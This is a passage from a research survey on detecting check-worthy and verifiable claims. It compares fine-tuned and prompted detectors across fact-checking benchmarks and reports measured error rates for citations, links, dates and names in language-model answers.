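The table compares the best fine-tuned and prompted detectors in several tests. It leaves out Amatya and colleagues' correction, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 0.90 on the CheckThat! 2024 data.

| Test set | Label | Fine-tuned | Prompted | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster, 1,032 sentences experts agreed on | Check-worthy | BERT, 0.94 | GPT-4-turbo, 0.93 | F1 | Majer and Šnajder |
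| Environmental claims | Check-worthy | BERT, 0.82 | GPT-4-turbo, 0.77 | F1 | Majer and Šnajder |
| ClaimBuster, 2016 debates | Check-worthy | XLM-RoBERTa, 0.79 | GPT-5.2, 0.84 | Weighted F1 | Amatya and colleagues |
| CheckThat! 2024, English | Check-worthy | XLM-RoBERTa, 0.75 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.86 | Weighted F1 | Amatya and colleagues |
| MultiCW, 16 languages | Check-worthy | mDeBERTa, 92% | Nemotron-4 340B, 79% | Accuracy | *MultiCW* |
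| CheckThat! 2022 tweets | Verifiable | RoBERTa with Wikipedia, 74% | GPT-4o with RAVE, 83% | Accuracy | Li and colleagues; Li and Zubiaga |
| PoliClaim speeches | Verifiable | RoBERTa with Wikipedia, 86% | AFaCTA, 86% | Accuracy | Li and colleagues |

Fine-tuned systems consistently beat prompted ones at CheckThat! up to 2024, according to *When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026). Newer prompted models have reversed this on English political text, at least against the start-up's own fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning keeps a large lead on MultiCW, but that test used prompted models from 2025 or earlier and gave them no examples.

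The two ClaimBuster rows also show how much a score depends on the choice of sentences. The 0.84 for GPT-5.2 includes its success at recognising sentences that don't need checking. Its F1 for check-worthy sentences alone was 0.69, far below the 0.93 that the older GPT-4-turbo scored on the other test. The prompts also differed, but the most likely reason for the gap is that Majer and Šnajder tested GPT-4-turbo on the 1,032 sentences on which three experts had agreed. These are probably the clearest cases, so 0.69 is a better guide to ordinary speech.

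### MultiCW and unseen languages

MultiCW contains 123,722 text samples in 16 languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Ukrainian and Chinese. Half are informal, such as social media posts, and half are formal. About half of the samples in each group are check-worthy. Health and politics are the most common topics. The samples come mainly from earlier CheckThat! data and collections of fact-checked claims, and the researchers filled gaps with machine translation and sentences from Wikipedia.

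To test how well the models handled languages absent from the fine-tuning data, the team prepared 27,761 more samples in Italian, Macedonian, Burmese and Dutch. The table shows each model's accuracy on the original languages, then on the new ones.

| Model | All text | Informal | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 92% → 87% | 88% → 83% | 97% → 90% |
| XLM-R | 92% → 81% | 87% → 73% | 97% → 90% |
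| LESA, an older design | 79% → 73% | 70% → 65% | 88% → 82% |

XLM-R and mDeBERTa scored almost the same on familiar languages, but on informal text in new languages XLM-R's score fell by 14 points and mDeBERTa's by less than 5. A good score on familiar languages therefore doesn't guarantee good transfer to new ones. Scores on the familiar languages ranged from about 80 percent for Arabic to between 96 and 98 percent for Portuguese, French and German.

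The high scores on formal text should be read with caution because the check-worthy and non-check-worthy samples came from different sources. The check-worthy ones came from fact-checkers' articles. The source datasets had no non-check-worthy formal samples, so the team took all of these from Wikipedia, reasoning that its contents are common knowledge. A classifier could therefore score well by distinguishing Wikipedia text from fact-checking articles, without learning which claims are worth checking. A prompted model, which never saw this pattern, would lose points whenever it flagged a Wikipedia sentence with a striking statistic. This may explain some of the fine-tuned models' lead.

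The test on new languages has a similar problem. The team translated most of the informal samples that were not check-worthy from ClaimBuster, whereas the training data used translations from another collection. The fall in accuracy may therefore reflect the change of source as well as language. The topics stayed broadly the same, so the test provides little evidence of how well the detector handles new subjects.

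The even split also makes the detectors look more precise than they would be in use. On balanced data, a detector with 87 percent recall and 87 percent specificity would be right in 87 percent of its flags. If only 24 percent of sentences were check-worthy, as in the ClaimBuster debates, it would be right in 68 percent.

### The objection that check-worthiness is subjective

If people can't agree on what deserves a check, a detector that matches one group's labels has only learned that group's preferences. The nine organisations that fact-checked the 2016 debates seem to disagree in this way, but their choices exaggerate the disagreement. Gencheva and colleagues point out that each followed its own editorial line and none tried to mark every check-worthy sentence. An organisation may have skipped a claim because it ran out of time.

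In a cleaner test by Ocampo and colleagues, three experts sorted 1,615 claims from messages on a white-supremacist forum into ClaimBuster's three classes. All three agreed on 52 percent of the claims. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.54. Merging the two classes that don't need checking raised it only to 0.57. Hateful messages may be harder to label than most text, but the experts were trained and used the same guidelines.

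Importance also changes with time and place. One of the hardest sentences to label in ClaimBuster, which needed 14 labels, was about Richard Nixon's position on Quemoy and Matsu, two islands that were an issue in the 1960 campaign. The guidelines asked labelers whether the public would want to know if such a claim was true, and the labelers were mostly students working half a century after the campaign.

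Li and colleagues respond that detectors should look for verifiable claims instead, because whether evidence could settle a statement depends less on the annotator's country, culture or time. Agreement figures collected by Majer and Šnajder give this some support. When annotators labelled political speeches for verifiability, agreement was 0.69 on a similar scale from chance to perfect. In two datasets labelled for check-worthiness, it was 0.47 for environmental claims and 0.41 for news. But these figures come from different texts and different statistics. The COVID-19 tweets allow a fairer comparison because annotators judged both properties in the same collection, and agreement there was only slightly higher for verifiability (0.75) than for check-worthiness (0.70).

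Verifiability also has borderline cases. PoliClaim's annotators could answer "maybe", and were then asked whether the sentence leaned towards fact or opinion. They counted "We are finally going to fix the darn roads" as factual, but all three models that Majer and Šnajder tested disagreed under every version of the guidelines.

Another answer to the objection is to accept that users differ and build the detector around one user's criteria. Gencheva and colleagues also trained models to predict the choices of individual organisations. With prompting, a newsroom can rewrite its criteria in an afternoon, and with Amatya and colleagues' method it can replace the labelled examples without retraining the model. A general-purpose chatbot has no single newsroom's criteria to follow, so it would do better to detect verifiable claims first and then select the ones that matter based on each reader's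 needs.

### Sentences that need a citation

Wikipedia offers a narrower standard for check-worthiness, and probably a more stable one, because its editors don't have to guess what the public currently cares about. They add the tag "citation needed" to statements that lack a source and ought to have one. Wright's *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2022) treats detecting such statements as a form of check-worthiness detection, and examines whether a detector trained on them transfers to rumours on Twitter and to political speeches.

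A tagged sentence almost certainly needs a source, but editors may have missed others that do too. Wright therefore uses positive-unlabelled learning, which treats the tagged sentences as known examples and the rest as a mixture of sentences that do and don't need a source. The same problem casts doubt on MultiCW's labels, which mark all its Wikipedia sentences as not check-worthy.

Scientific papers supply a similar signal on a large scale, because their authors have already added citations to the sentences they thought needed them. Wright's dataset CiteWorth uses these citations as labels for training detectors of "cite-worthy" sentences. The labels reflect a field's citation habits, and a sentence without a citation may report the authors' own result, which can still be wrong.

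In text written by a language model, a citation-need detector would flag a statistic without a source or an unsupported causal claim. But a tool that skipped every sentence with a citation would miss the 34 percent figure in the hospital paragraph, which cites an invented source, Okafor and Lindqvist.

### Agreement with labels and the truth of claims

These scores all measure agreement with human labels that don't record whether a claim was true, so the scores can't show a detector's lift.

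The mix of sentence types in the ClaimBuster dataset limits the lift. Opinions and questions can't be false in the relevant sense, so the comparison should cover only the factual sentences, about 70 percent of which are check-worthy. Even if every false statement in the debates were check-worthy, the lift would be at most 1.4. On this dataset, a detector mostly separates claims from other kinds of sentence, which spares readers from trying to verify opinions but does little to show which claims are wrong.

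Many of MultiCW's check-worthy samples come from fact-checkers' files, where false claims are likely to be common. But fact-checkers often choose a claim because they already suspect it, so the error rate in their files is weak evidence about other claims of the same kind. Measuring lift requires checking all the claims in a complete text, the unflagged ones as carefully as the flagged ones.

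## Detector tests on text written by language models

Developers who want to flag claims in a chatbot's answers could reuse the detectors built for debates and tweets. It is doubtful whether these detectors would work on such answers, which usually contain more facts than debates or tweets, have a more neutral tone and address a single person.

The density of facts is the easiest difference to measure. About two-thirds of the sentences in the ClaimBuster debates were non-factual. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found an average of 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies written by GPT-4, 1.90 in its answers to history questions, 0.92 in its responses to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared online, and 0.03 in its short stories. A detector trained to pick out the few claims in a speech full of opinions may flag nearly all of a biography.

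Debates also give a detector clues that a chatbot's answer lacks, such as applause and mentions of an opponent. A model can write real and invented dates in the same style.

The usual definition of check-worthiness is even harder to apply to text written by language models, because it centres on public interest. Ocampo and colleagues call a claim check-worthy if a typical member of the public might reasonably ask whether it is true. Amatya and colleagues prompt their detectors to put society-wide claims backed by numbers or studies at the top of the scale, and personal stories and logistics near the bottom. But if someone asks a chatbot whether grapefruit juice is safe with their particular tablets, a wrong answer could put them in hospital, even though no newspaper would check it.

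*MedFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied public-interest criteria to a model's answers to Chinese medical questions. A second model judged each claim by its popularity, public interest, impact and timeliness, and people corrected its choices. In one example, a patient with gastritis asked about heartburn and nausea. The filter kept the claim that certain drugs reduce stomach acid but dropped the claim that a hot water bottle can relieve stomach pain, even though the patient could act on that advice the same evening.

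The team then compared the 7,409 check-worthy claims with evidence from the web. The evidence fully supported 66 percent of them, partly supported 21 percent and contradicted 1 percent. The rest were unresolved. A reader who checked every flagged claim would look up about 100 to find one that the evidence contradicted. Chen and colleagues did not verify the claims they had dropped, so lift cannot be calculated from their figures.

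### When almost every claim is check-worthy

*Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) defines check-worthiness by what the person asking the model wants to know, rather than what the public wants to know. It assumes that this person wants to know whether every factual claim in the answer is true, so "check-worthy" means almost the same as "factual".

The study used 94 answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, chosen because they were likely to contain errors. Some were responses to questions from the team or from Twitter users who had posted ChatGPT's mistakes. The others were responses to questions from a public collection, and the team kept only those in which an automatic checker could support less than 20 percent of the claims. The error rate is therefore a poor guide to ordinary answers in 2023 and an even poorer one to answers from current models. The study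 still shows what happens to lift when a flag covers almost everything.

Ten annotators, working in pairs, split the answers into 678 atomic claims. They judged 661 check-worthy, classed 16 as opinions and found one that was not a claim at all. Of the 661, 159 were false and 30 remained undecided after a manual search. Flagging every check-worthy claim gives:

precision = 159 ÷ 661 = 24.1%

base rate = 159 ÷ 678 = 23.5%

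lift = 24.1 ÷ 23.5 = 1.03

A reader who checks ten flagged items would find 2.41 false claims on average, compared with 2.35 for ten items chosen at random. The detector flags every false claim, but it leaves only 17 items unflagged, and few readers would have tried to look those up anyway.

A shorter list of claims to check would have saved a lot of work. Labelling an answer of 50 to 150 words took 15 to 30 minutes with software the team had built for the task. Without it, labelling a 120-word answer took about an hour and a half.

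Wang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to find the factual statements without giving it any examples. It was less accurate than flagging everything, scoring 81.4 percent against 89.1 percent on sentences and 93.2 percent against 97.5 percent on atomic claims. Flagging everything is highly accurate when nearly every item deserves a flag, so the team also measured how well each method separated the two classes, using the average of their F1 scores. On this measure, ChatGPT did better on sentences (0.66 against 0.47) but slightly worse on claims (0.32 against 0.33).

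The sentence scores imply that ChatGPT left 68 of the 311 sentences unmarked. Of those, 22 had nothing to check, so a reader could safely have skipped them, but the other 46 contained a factual statement and carried no warning.

Whether a claim needed a manual search was a more informative signal. Evidence collected by a program was enough to reach a verdict on 439 claims, and about 19 percent of these were false. The annotators had to search manually for evidence on the other 222, and 76 of those (34 percent) were false, which is 1.4 times the rate for all the check-worthy claims. A claim that the first search doesn't settle is therefore worth checking more closely, although many of the claims that needed a manual search were true and concerned little-known people, companies or places.

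### Finding the sentences that contain a claim

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, tested detectors on a larger set of answers, which were not selected for their errors. The set contained 396 answers that Microsoft's Copilot had based on web searches. Three people sorted the 6,490 sentences by whether they contained a factual claim, with instructions to ignore whether the claim was true or relevant to the question.

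Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the main round. It was 0.86 for the 82 percent of sentences where both annotators felt confident. People therefore seem able to learn to judge fairly consistently whether sentences in model answers are verifiable.

Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, Claimify, uses a language model in three stages:

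1. In selection, the model looks for verifiable content and cuts the rest. From a sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it kept the figure and removed the adjective.
2. In disambiguation, the model looks for phrases with more than one meaning. One answer mentioned "the announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi", which could mean that Taniguchi announced the project or that he created it. If the question and the preceding sentences don't settle the meaning, Claimify drops the entire sentence.
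3. In decomposition, the model splits what remains into claims that make sense alone. It puts context from elsewhere in square brackets, so a reader can see what it added.

The comparison ran every method on GPT-4o and covered 5,900 sentences, 63 percent of which contained a factual claim. The table converts the published precision and recall into results for 100 sentences. For example, Claimify's recall of 0.939 and precision of 0.932 give 63 × 0.939 ÷ 0.932 = 63.5 flags. Factcheck-GPT is Wang and colleagues' sentence classifier, and VeriScore extracts verifiable claims.

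| Method | Sentences flagged | Factual sentences missed | Needless flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 100 | 0 | 37 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 76.6 | 2.5 | 16.1 |
| Claimify | 63.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| VeriScore | 43.5 | 20.3 | 0.8 |

Claimify made the fewest mistakes overall, but the test probably favoured it. One of its designers was among the three annotators and settled most of their disagreements, so the labels may follow the same definition of a factual claim as Claimify's prompts. The comparison also left out sentences that Claimify had dropped as ambiguous. In practice, those sentences would not be flagged, even if they also contained a clear, false statement.

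A flagged sentence can also lose its most important detail when the method turns it into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson broke the sentences into smaller pieces of information and counted how many of the verifiable pieces appeared in the extracted claims. Claimify's claims covered 88 percent and VeriScore's 56 percent. In the hospital paragraph, if a method extracted "the messages cut missed doses" without "by 34 percent", a checker would verify that missed doses fell but not by how much.

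Flagging sentences can give a higher lift than flagging atomic claims. A perfect detector would mark 63 of 100 Copilot sentences, for a lift of 100 ÷ 63, or about 1.6. As in the debates, the gain comes entirely from skipping sentences without a factual claim, such as introductions, opinions and advice. Claimify extracted about 32 claims from the average Copilot answer, far more than most readers would look up.

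The annotators' guidelines classify recommendations as unverifiable, along with opinions and speculation. Under that rule, "Take two tablets every four hours" contains no factual claim, even though it implies that the dose is safe. To avoid missing such claims, a flagger for medical or legal answers would need to turn instructions into the claims they depend on.

### Dropping claims as irrelevant

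Another way to shorten the list is to drop claims that have little to do with the question. SAFE, an earlier method for scoring long answers, does this just before it searches for evidence. A language model extracts the claims, rewrites them to stand alone, and then judges whether each is relevant enough to check. The SAFE paper gives the example of an answer about the Eiffel Tower that also mentions that the Nile is in Egypt.

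Song and colleagues report that they never saw a model stray like this in their experiments. When they ran SAFE on five texts, the relevance check removed 11 percent of 211 claims, and 58 percent of the removed claims (about 13) were relevant. The others were tautologies or not claims at all, and SAFE should not have extracted them.

One lost claim, from a reply to a question about beautifully decorated castles, gave the construction dates of the Castello Maniace in Siracusa. SAFE judged it irrelevant. Five texts are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they show a serious weakness in this kind of filter, since nobody will later check a false claim that it drops.

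VeriScore prompts a model to extract claims about a single event or state, with any details of time and place needed to identify it, and to leave out opinions, advice and fiction. It has no relevance check. Three raters compared its lists of claims with SAFE's, judging which had more verifiable and less unverifiable content, and preferred VeriScore's 93 percent of the time.

VeriScore missed about a third of the factual sentences in the Copilot answers. This may be acceptable in a tool for comparing models, because a score can be informative without covering every claim. It is a bigger problem in a tool that flags claims for checking, because readers may assume an unmarked sentence is safe.

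Claims that pass a strict test of verifiability can still be hard to verify. Song and colleagues gave annotators 320 extracted claims, each with up to ten search results. The results supported 55 percent of the claims, contradicted 3 percent and left 42 percent unsettled. Many of the unsettled claims linked two facts. A search can confirm that Chuck Norris won a karate championship in 1968 and that people regard him as a great martial artist, but may not show that the victory "solidified" his reputation. The claim about habit in the hospital paragraph has the same problem.

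### Claims that answer the question directly

A flagger could instead select the claims that matter most to the question. Wang and colleagues labelled claims by importance in Factcheck-Bench, but this hardly narrowed the list. They rated 419 of the 678 claims most important, 227 intermediate and 32 less important, and concluded that users care about almost the whole answer.

Flagging only the claims that are vital to the answer gives a shorter list. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question. For questions with a single answer, such as how many planets the solar system has, an average response contained 22.4 claims, of which 4.3 were vital. For open-ended questions, 11.3 of 29.0 were vital.

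Altering a key fact in each response barely changed scores that count all claims equally. One altered response said that Geronimo belonged to the Sioux instead of the Apache. This made the answer to the question wrong, but it was only one error among many correct details.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) report whether such important claims are also more likely to be false. Their JSFactCheckBench dataset contains 1,913 claims from eleven models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked every claim and labelled about 25 percent as direct answers to the question, 65 percent as supplementary and 9 percent as irrelevant. The table covers only the claims that the evidence supported or refuted.

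| Role of the claim | Supported | Refuted | Share refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 250 | 70 | 21.9% |
| Supplementary | 625 | 172 | 21.6% |
| Irrelevant | 54 | 8 | 12.9% |
| All | 929 | 250 | 21.2% |

Flagging only the direct answers gives a lift of 21.9 ÷ 21.2, or 1.03. The lift for Factcheck-Bench is the same because its flag covers almost every claim, whereas here the flag is selective but the direct answers are about as likely to be false as the supplementary claims. The 21 percent error rate is a poor guide to current chatbots, since the questions were about misinformation and the answers came from older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.

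A flag based on importance can still reduce harm. One answer included the false claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. Someone who believes this might hesitate to call one in an emergency, while a mistake about the history of the ambulance service would probably do no harm.

Automatic checkers, however, are less accurate on direct answers than on supplementary claims. Niwa and colleagues gave six models each claim with text from the web page that the annotators had used, and asked whether the text supported the claim, refuted it or left it unsettled. All six were less accurate on direct answers, by 4 to 12 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them. Sonnet 5, the most accurate overall, scored 67 percent on direct answers and 77 percent on supplementary claims. Both groups had almost the same mix of supported, refuted and unsettled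 claims, so the mix doesn't explain the gap.

The four open models also became much more likely to accept a claim when Niwa and colleagues added the question and the full answer. LLM-jp-4, which was given the deciding passage in both cases, labelled 54 percent of claims as supported without the full answer and 93 percent with it.

Removing context can also cause mistakes. Metropolitansky and Larson had an automatic checker judge both extracted claims and fuller versions of the same claims. The verdicts differed for about 12 percent of Claimify's claims. In their example, "John Smith supports government regulations" leaves out that Smith was speaking on a podcast about electric cars, so a checker might reject the claim because of his views on healthcare. A flagger should therefore add the necessary context to the claim before passing it on, and leave out the rest of the answer.

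### A direct test of transfer

No published study appears to have trained a detector on debates or social media posts, run it unchanged on model answers and measured its lift. *WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It tested criteria from the earlier research on 3,000 real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4.1 judged 121,905 claims with two prompts, one based on Hassan and colleagues' debate study and the other on Majer and Šnajder's work.

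People also labelled 200 of the claims, 100 from each of two extraction methods. The table compares the debate prompt with flagging every claim.

| Claims from | Check-worthy, according to people | Debate prompt: precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple extraction prompt | 40 of 100 | 61% | 90% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| VeriScore | 64 of 100 | 76% | 91% | 0.83 | 0.78 |

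The debate criteria transferred to some extent. They flagged nine-tenths of the claims people wanted to check, but on VeriScore's claims they also flagged half of those people thought not worth checking. The prompt flagged 91 percent of the full set of VeriScore's claims, so the share of check-worthy claims among those flagged can be only slightly higher than in the full set.

This tested written criteria, which GPT-4.1 can apply to a new kind of text, whereas a classifier trained on debates may have learned the vocabulary and rhythm of political speech. Joko and colleagues didn't check whether the claims were true, so nobody knows whether the flagged claims contained more errors.

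Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison provides similar evidence about detecting verifiable claims with AFaCTA, a set of prompts from research on political speeches. AFaCTA found 94.5 percent of the factual sentences in Copilot's answers but also flagged 40 percent of the sentences without a factual claim.

A direct test would start with current models' answers to a random sample of real requests. The sample should include more than factual questions. In *WildClaims*, only a third of requests explicitly sought information, and one user who asked for a fake lawsuit received a document that cited a non-existent law. Researchers would then split the answers into claims with one fixed method and collect two sets of labels. The people who made the requests would say which claims they wanted checked. Fact-checkers who couldn't see the detectors' flags would determine whether each claim was true,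 including those that no detector had flagged.

The test would include detectors trained on ClaimBuster and on CheckThat! tweets, with no further training on model answers. Each would rank the claims and flag the same share, such as the top 20 percent. The comparisons should include random flagging, a simple search for names, figures and citations, a detector trained on model answers, and the model's own confidence. Agreement with the askers' labels would measure how well the detectors transfer to model answers, and the error rate among flagged claims would give the lift.

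Such a test is affordable. If 5 percent of claims were false and a detector flagged 20 percent of them, about 2,600 claims would give an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a lift of 1.5 from no lift. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 to check each claim, so the test would cost about $20,000 at that rate. It would actually need somewhat more claims, because errors in the same answer tend to occur together.

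A detector could agree well with the askers' labels and still have a lift of 1. If it had a high lift but agreed poorly with the labels, it would have found a pattern in the errors, possibly in claims that the askers didn't care about.

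## Error rates for citations, figures and names

Among the claims that a simple flagger can spot, error rates are best measured for citations, because a program can look up thousands of them in a database. There is less evidence for dates, names and figures, and few studies count errors in the ordinary sentences around them, although those counts are needed to calculate lift.

A citation can fail in three ways, and each needs a different check. If Okafor and Lindqvist never wrote the article in the hospital paragraph, the citation is invented. If they published it in 2017 instead of 2019, a detail is wrong but a reader can still find the article. If the article exists but reports a fall of 14 percent, the citation is accurate but doesn't support the claim of 34 percent. Most studies count only invented works, and they differ on how garbled a citation must be to count as invented.

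### Invented works and garbled details

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science. A program then searched for each title in academic databases and, if necessary, on the web. It marked a citation as invalid if no title it found was more than 90 percent similar to the cited one, compared letter by letter.

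| Model | Released | Invalid citations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 14% |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 22% |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 24% |
| Kimi K2 | September 2025 | 42% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 46% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 59% |
| ERNIE 4.5 21B | June 2025 | 72% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | April 2025 | 79% |
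| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 80% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 87% |
| Hunyuan A13B | June 2025 | 95% |

The program compared only titles, so it accepted citations with a real title but the wrong authors or year. The rates therefore cover invented works and works with badly garbled titles. They are probably higher than in ordinary use, since a model that could correctly name only six suitable works still had to list at least ten. Xu and colleagues call the rates a controlled baseline.

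The share of invalid citations rose from 28 percent for works dated 2000 to 99 percent for works dated 2025, so the year was a strong clue to whether a citation was invalid. Recent works appear in few training documents, or in none if they came out after a model's training data ends. Famous papers, such as the one that introduced the image-analysis network U-Net, were cited repeatedly. Flagging only the citations dated 2025 gives a lift of 98.75 ÷ 50.29, or almost 2, the maximum when half of all citations are invalid.

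Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, drew the line differently. The audit covered ten models working from memory: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Small 3. It compared each of their 69,557 citations with three databases and scored the best match:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

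Counting every score below 80 as a hallucination gives rates from 11 percent for GPT-5-mini to 57 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a cut-off of 65, the range shrinks to between 9 percent for GPT-5-mini and 24 percent for Kimi K2.5. The published shares give this breakdown for 100 citations:

| Best match | Naser's description | Citations in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | Confirmed | 58 |
| 65 to 79 | Probably real | 24 |
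| 50 to 64 | Corrupted version of a real title | 13 |
| 30 to 49 | Loosely based on a real work | 2 |
| Below 30 | Fabricated | 3 |

GPT-4.1-mini searched the web for 75 of the "probably real" citations and found 71, so the lower range is a better estimate of how often these models invent a work. The bands still mix invented works with real ones cited incorrectly. A citation with the right title and authors but the wrong year scores 80 and passes, but if the authors are also wrong, it scores 60 and fails.

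Two models appear in both studies. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a 14 percent error rate in both, using Naser's lower cut-off. Llama 4 Maverick had 46 percent in one and 12 percent in the other, so the request can matter as much as the model. Error rates also vary by subject. Using the stricter cut-off, Naser found 27 percent for artificial intelligence and 50 percent for structural engineering, whose journals are mostly behind paywalls.

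Naser found two ways to rank citations without a database, which could help a reader decide where to start when every citation is flagged. One is to repeat the request. Of the citations that a model gave in only one of three runs, 29 percent matched a real work, compared with 89 percent of those it gave at least twice. The other is a classifier that reads only the citation's text. Its AUC was 0.88, and it averaged 0.83 on models it had not trained on, though it was only 0.67 on Kimi K2.5. The citations labelled hallucinated for this test tended to list fewer authors and seldom included "et al.", but most of them were probably real, so the classifier may partly have learned to spot incomplete details.

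Naser also asked the models about the same topics without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Flagging citations would therefore not catch any errors in these answers.

### Links from models with web search

Xu and colleagues ran their requests with and without web search and found no consistent difference. A model with a search tool can still cite sources it didn't find by searching.

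*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links in answers from ten systems with web search. It counted a dead link as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy of the page. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may once have existed.

| System, all with web search | Dead links | Hallucinated links |
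|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The two deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, hallucinated 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for the other eight systems. Google's agent accounts for this gap, because it supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and OpenAI's agent hallucinated a smaller share than most of the other systems. Google's agent cited 113 links per question, so an average report would contain about 15 hallucinated ones. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited,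 but they couldn't confirm this from outside.

In a second test, on questions written by experts in 32 fields, 4.2 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's links were dead, compared with 8.5 percent of GPT-5.1's and 9.4 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Claude's rate was 4 percent in mathematics and 17 percent in medicine.

These rates are lower than most of those for citations from memory, but the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of search, because getting a link right is different from getting a title right. A working link can also lead to an unrelated page. None of the three studies checked whether the cited works supported the claims.

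They also don't cover models from the second half of 2026, which may do much better, although progress has been uneven. By Naser's lower cut-off, the error rate fell from 17 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 9 percent for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 19 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 23 percent for Haiku 4.5.

### Dates, names and quantities

*FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between types of fact. It is a collection of facts from the database Wikidata linked to passages in Wikipedia. The researchers turned facts into questions, such as when Albert Einstein was born, and put them to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without web search. The table gives GPT-4o's error rates on English facts. The lift column divides each rate by the average of the four, 23.8 percent, because the four groups were the same size in the full sample. The paper's overall rate is slightly lower, at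 22.4 percent.

| Type of fact | Wrong answers | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and periods | 34.2% | 1.4 |
| People and organisations | 31.7% | 1.3 |
| Quantities | 16.5% | 0.7 |
| Places | 12.8% | 0.5 |

A reader who checked only the quantities would find fewer errors than one who checked facts at random. A flagger that marked only dates, people and organisations would flag half of the facts, with a lift of about 1.4. But the usual simple flagger marks names, dates and figures alike, so it would flag every fact in this sample, for a lift of 1.

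The sample has no causal claims, explanations or descriptions, so it can't show whether dates are riskier than those. GPT-4o also had to answer questions chosen by somebody else, while a model writing freely can leave out a date it can't give reliably.

Answers about dates and numbers were also more likely than average to contain hallucinations in an older set of real conversations. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, labelled 800 answers that 25 models gave to members of the public between April and August 2023. They found hallucinations in 31 percent of the answers overall. The rate was 60 percent for answers about mathematics and numbers, 60 percent for those about dates and calendars, and 42 percent for those about AI models.

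Dividing 60 by 31 gives a lift of 1.9, but this applies to whole answers on a topic, not to the numbers within them. An answer about arithmetic, for example, can be wrong because of a faulty reasoning step. The labels also included answers that didn't do what the user asked, such as one that described amphetamine when the user wanted to know how to make it. Only 157 of the 251 hallucinated answers conflicted with known facts. The 24 topics averaged only about 33 answers each.

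*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested models that are now mostly outdated. GPT-4 got 33 percent of scientific references wrong, 13 percent of the facts in biographies, 4 percent of the software packages it imported into programs and 3 percent of the statements in summaries. The reference and biography rates aren't directly comparable, because the reference prompts asked for studies supporting false claims, such as that chloroquine cures coronavirus, while the biography prompts simply asked for a biography.

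The conclusion could change depending on how often the other claims in an answer are false. Suppose one claim in ten is a citation and 17 percent of citations are false, the average rate at Naser's lower cut-off. If 5 percent of the other claims are false, the base rate is 6.2 percent and flagging citations has a lift of 2.7. If 17 percent of the other claims are false too, the lift is 1. None of these studies counted errors in both the citations and the surrounding claims of the same answers, so we can't tell from the citation rates which case is closer to the truth.

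### Errors in interpretation, attribution and coverage

A model that works from documents has less need to invent a name or date, because the documents contain the right ones. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 false statements in summaries by the better models and found that 83 percent came from misreading the text and 17 percent from adding outside information. Some misreadings produce a wrong name, which a flag could catch. A test designed around journalists' work found errors that are harder to flag.

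Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about efforts to ban TikTok in the United States. In July and August 2025 they gave 10, 100 or all 300 documents to ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites the user's own documents, though ChatGPT could take no more than 100. They asked five questions, ranging from a broad request for the main arguments to detailed questions about particular court cases.

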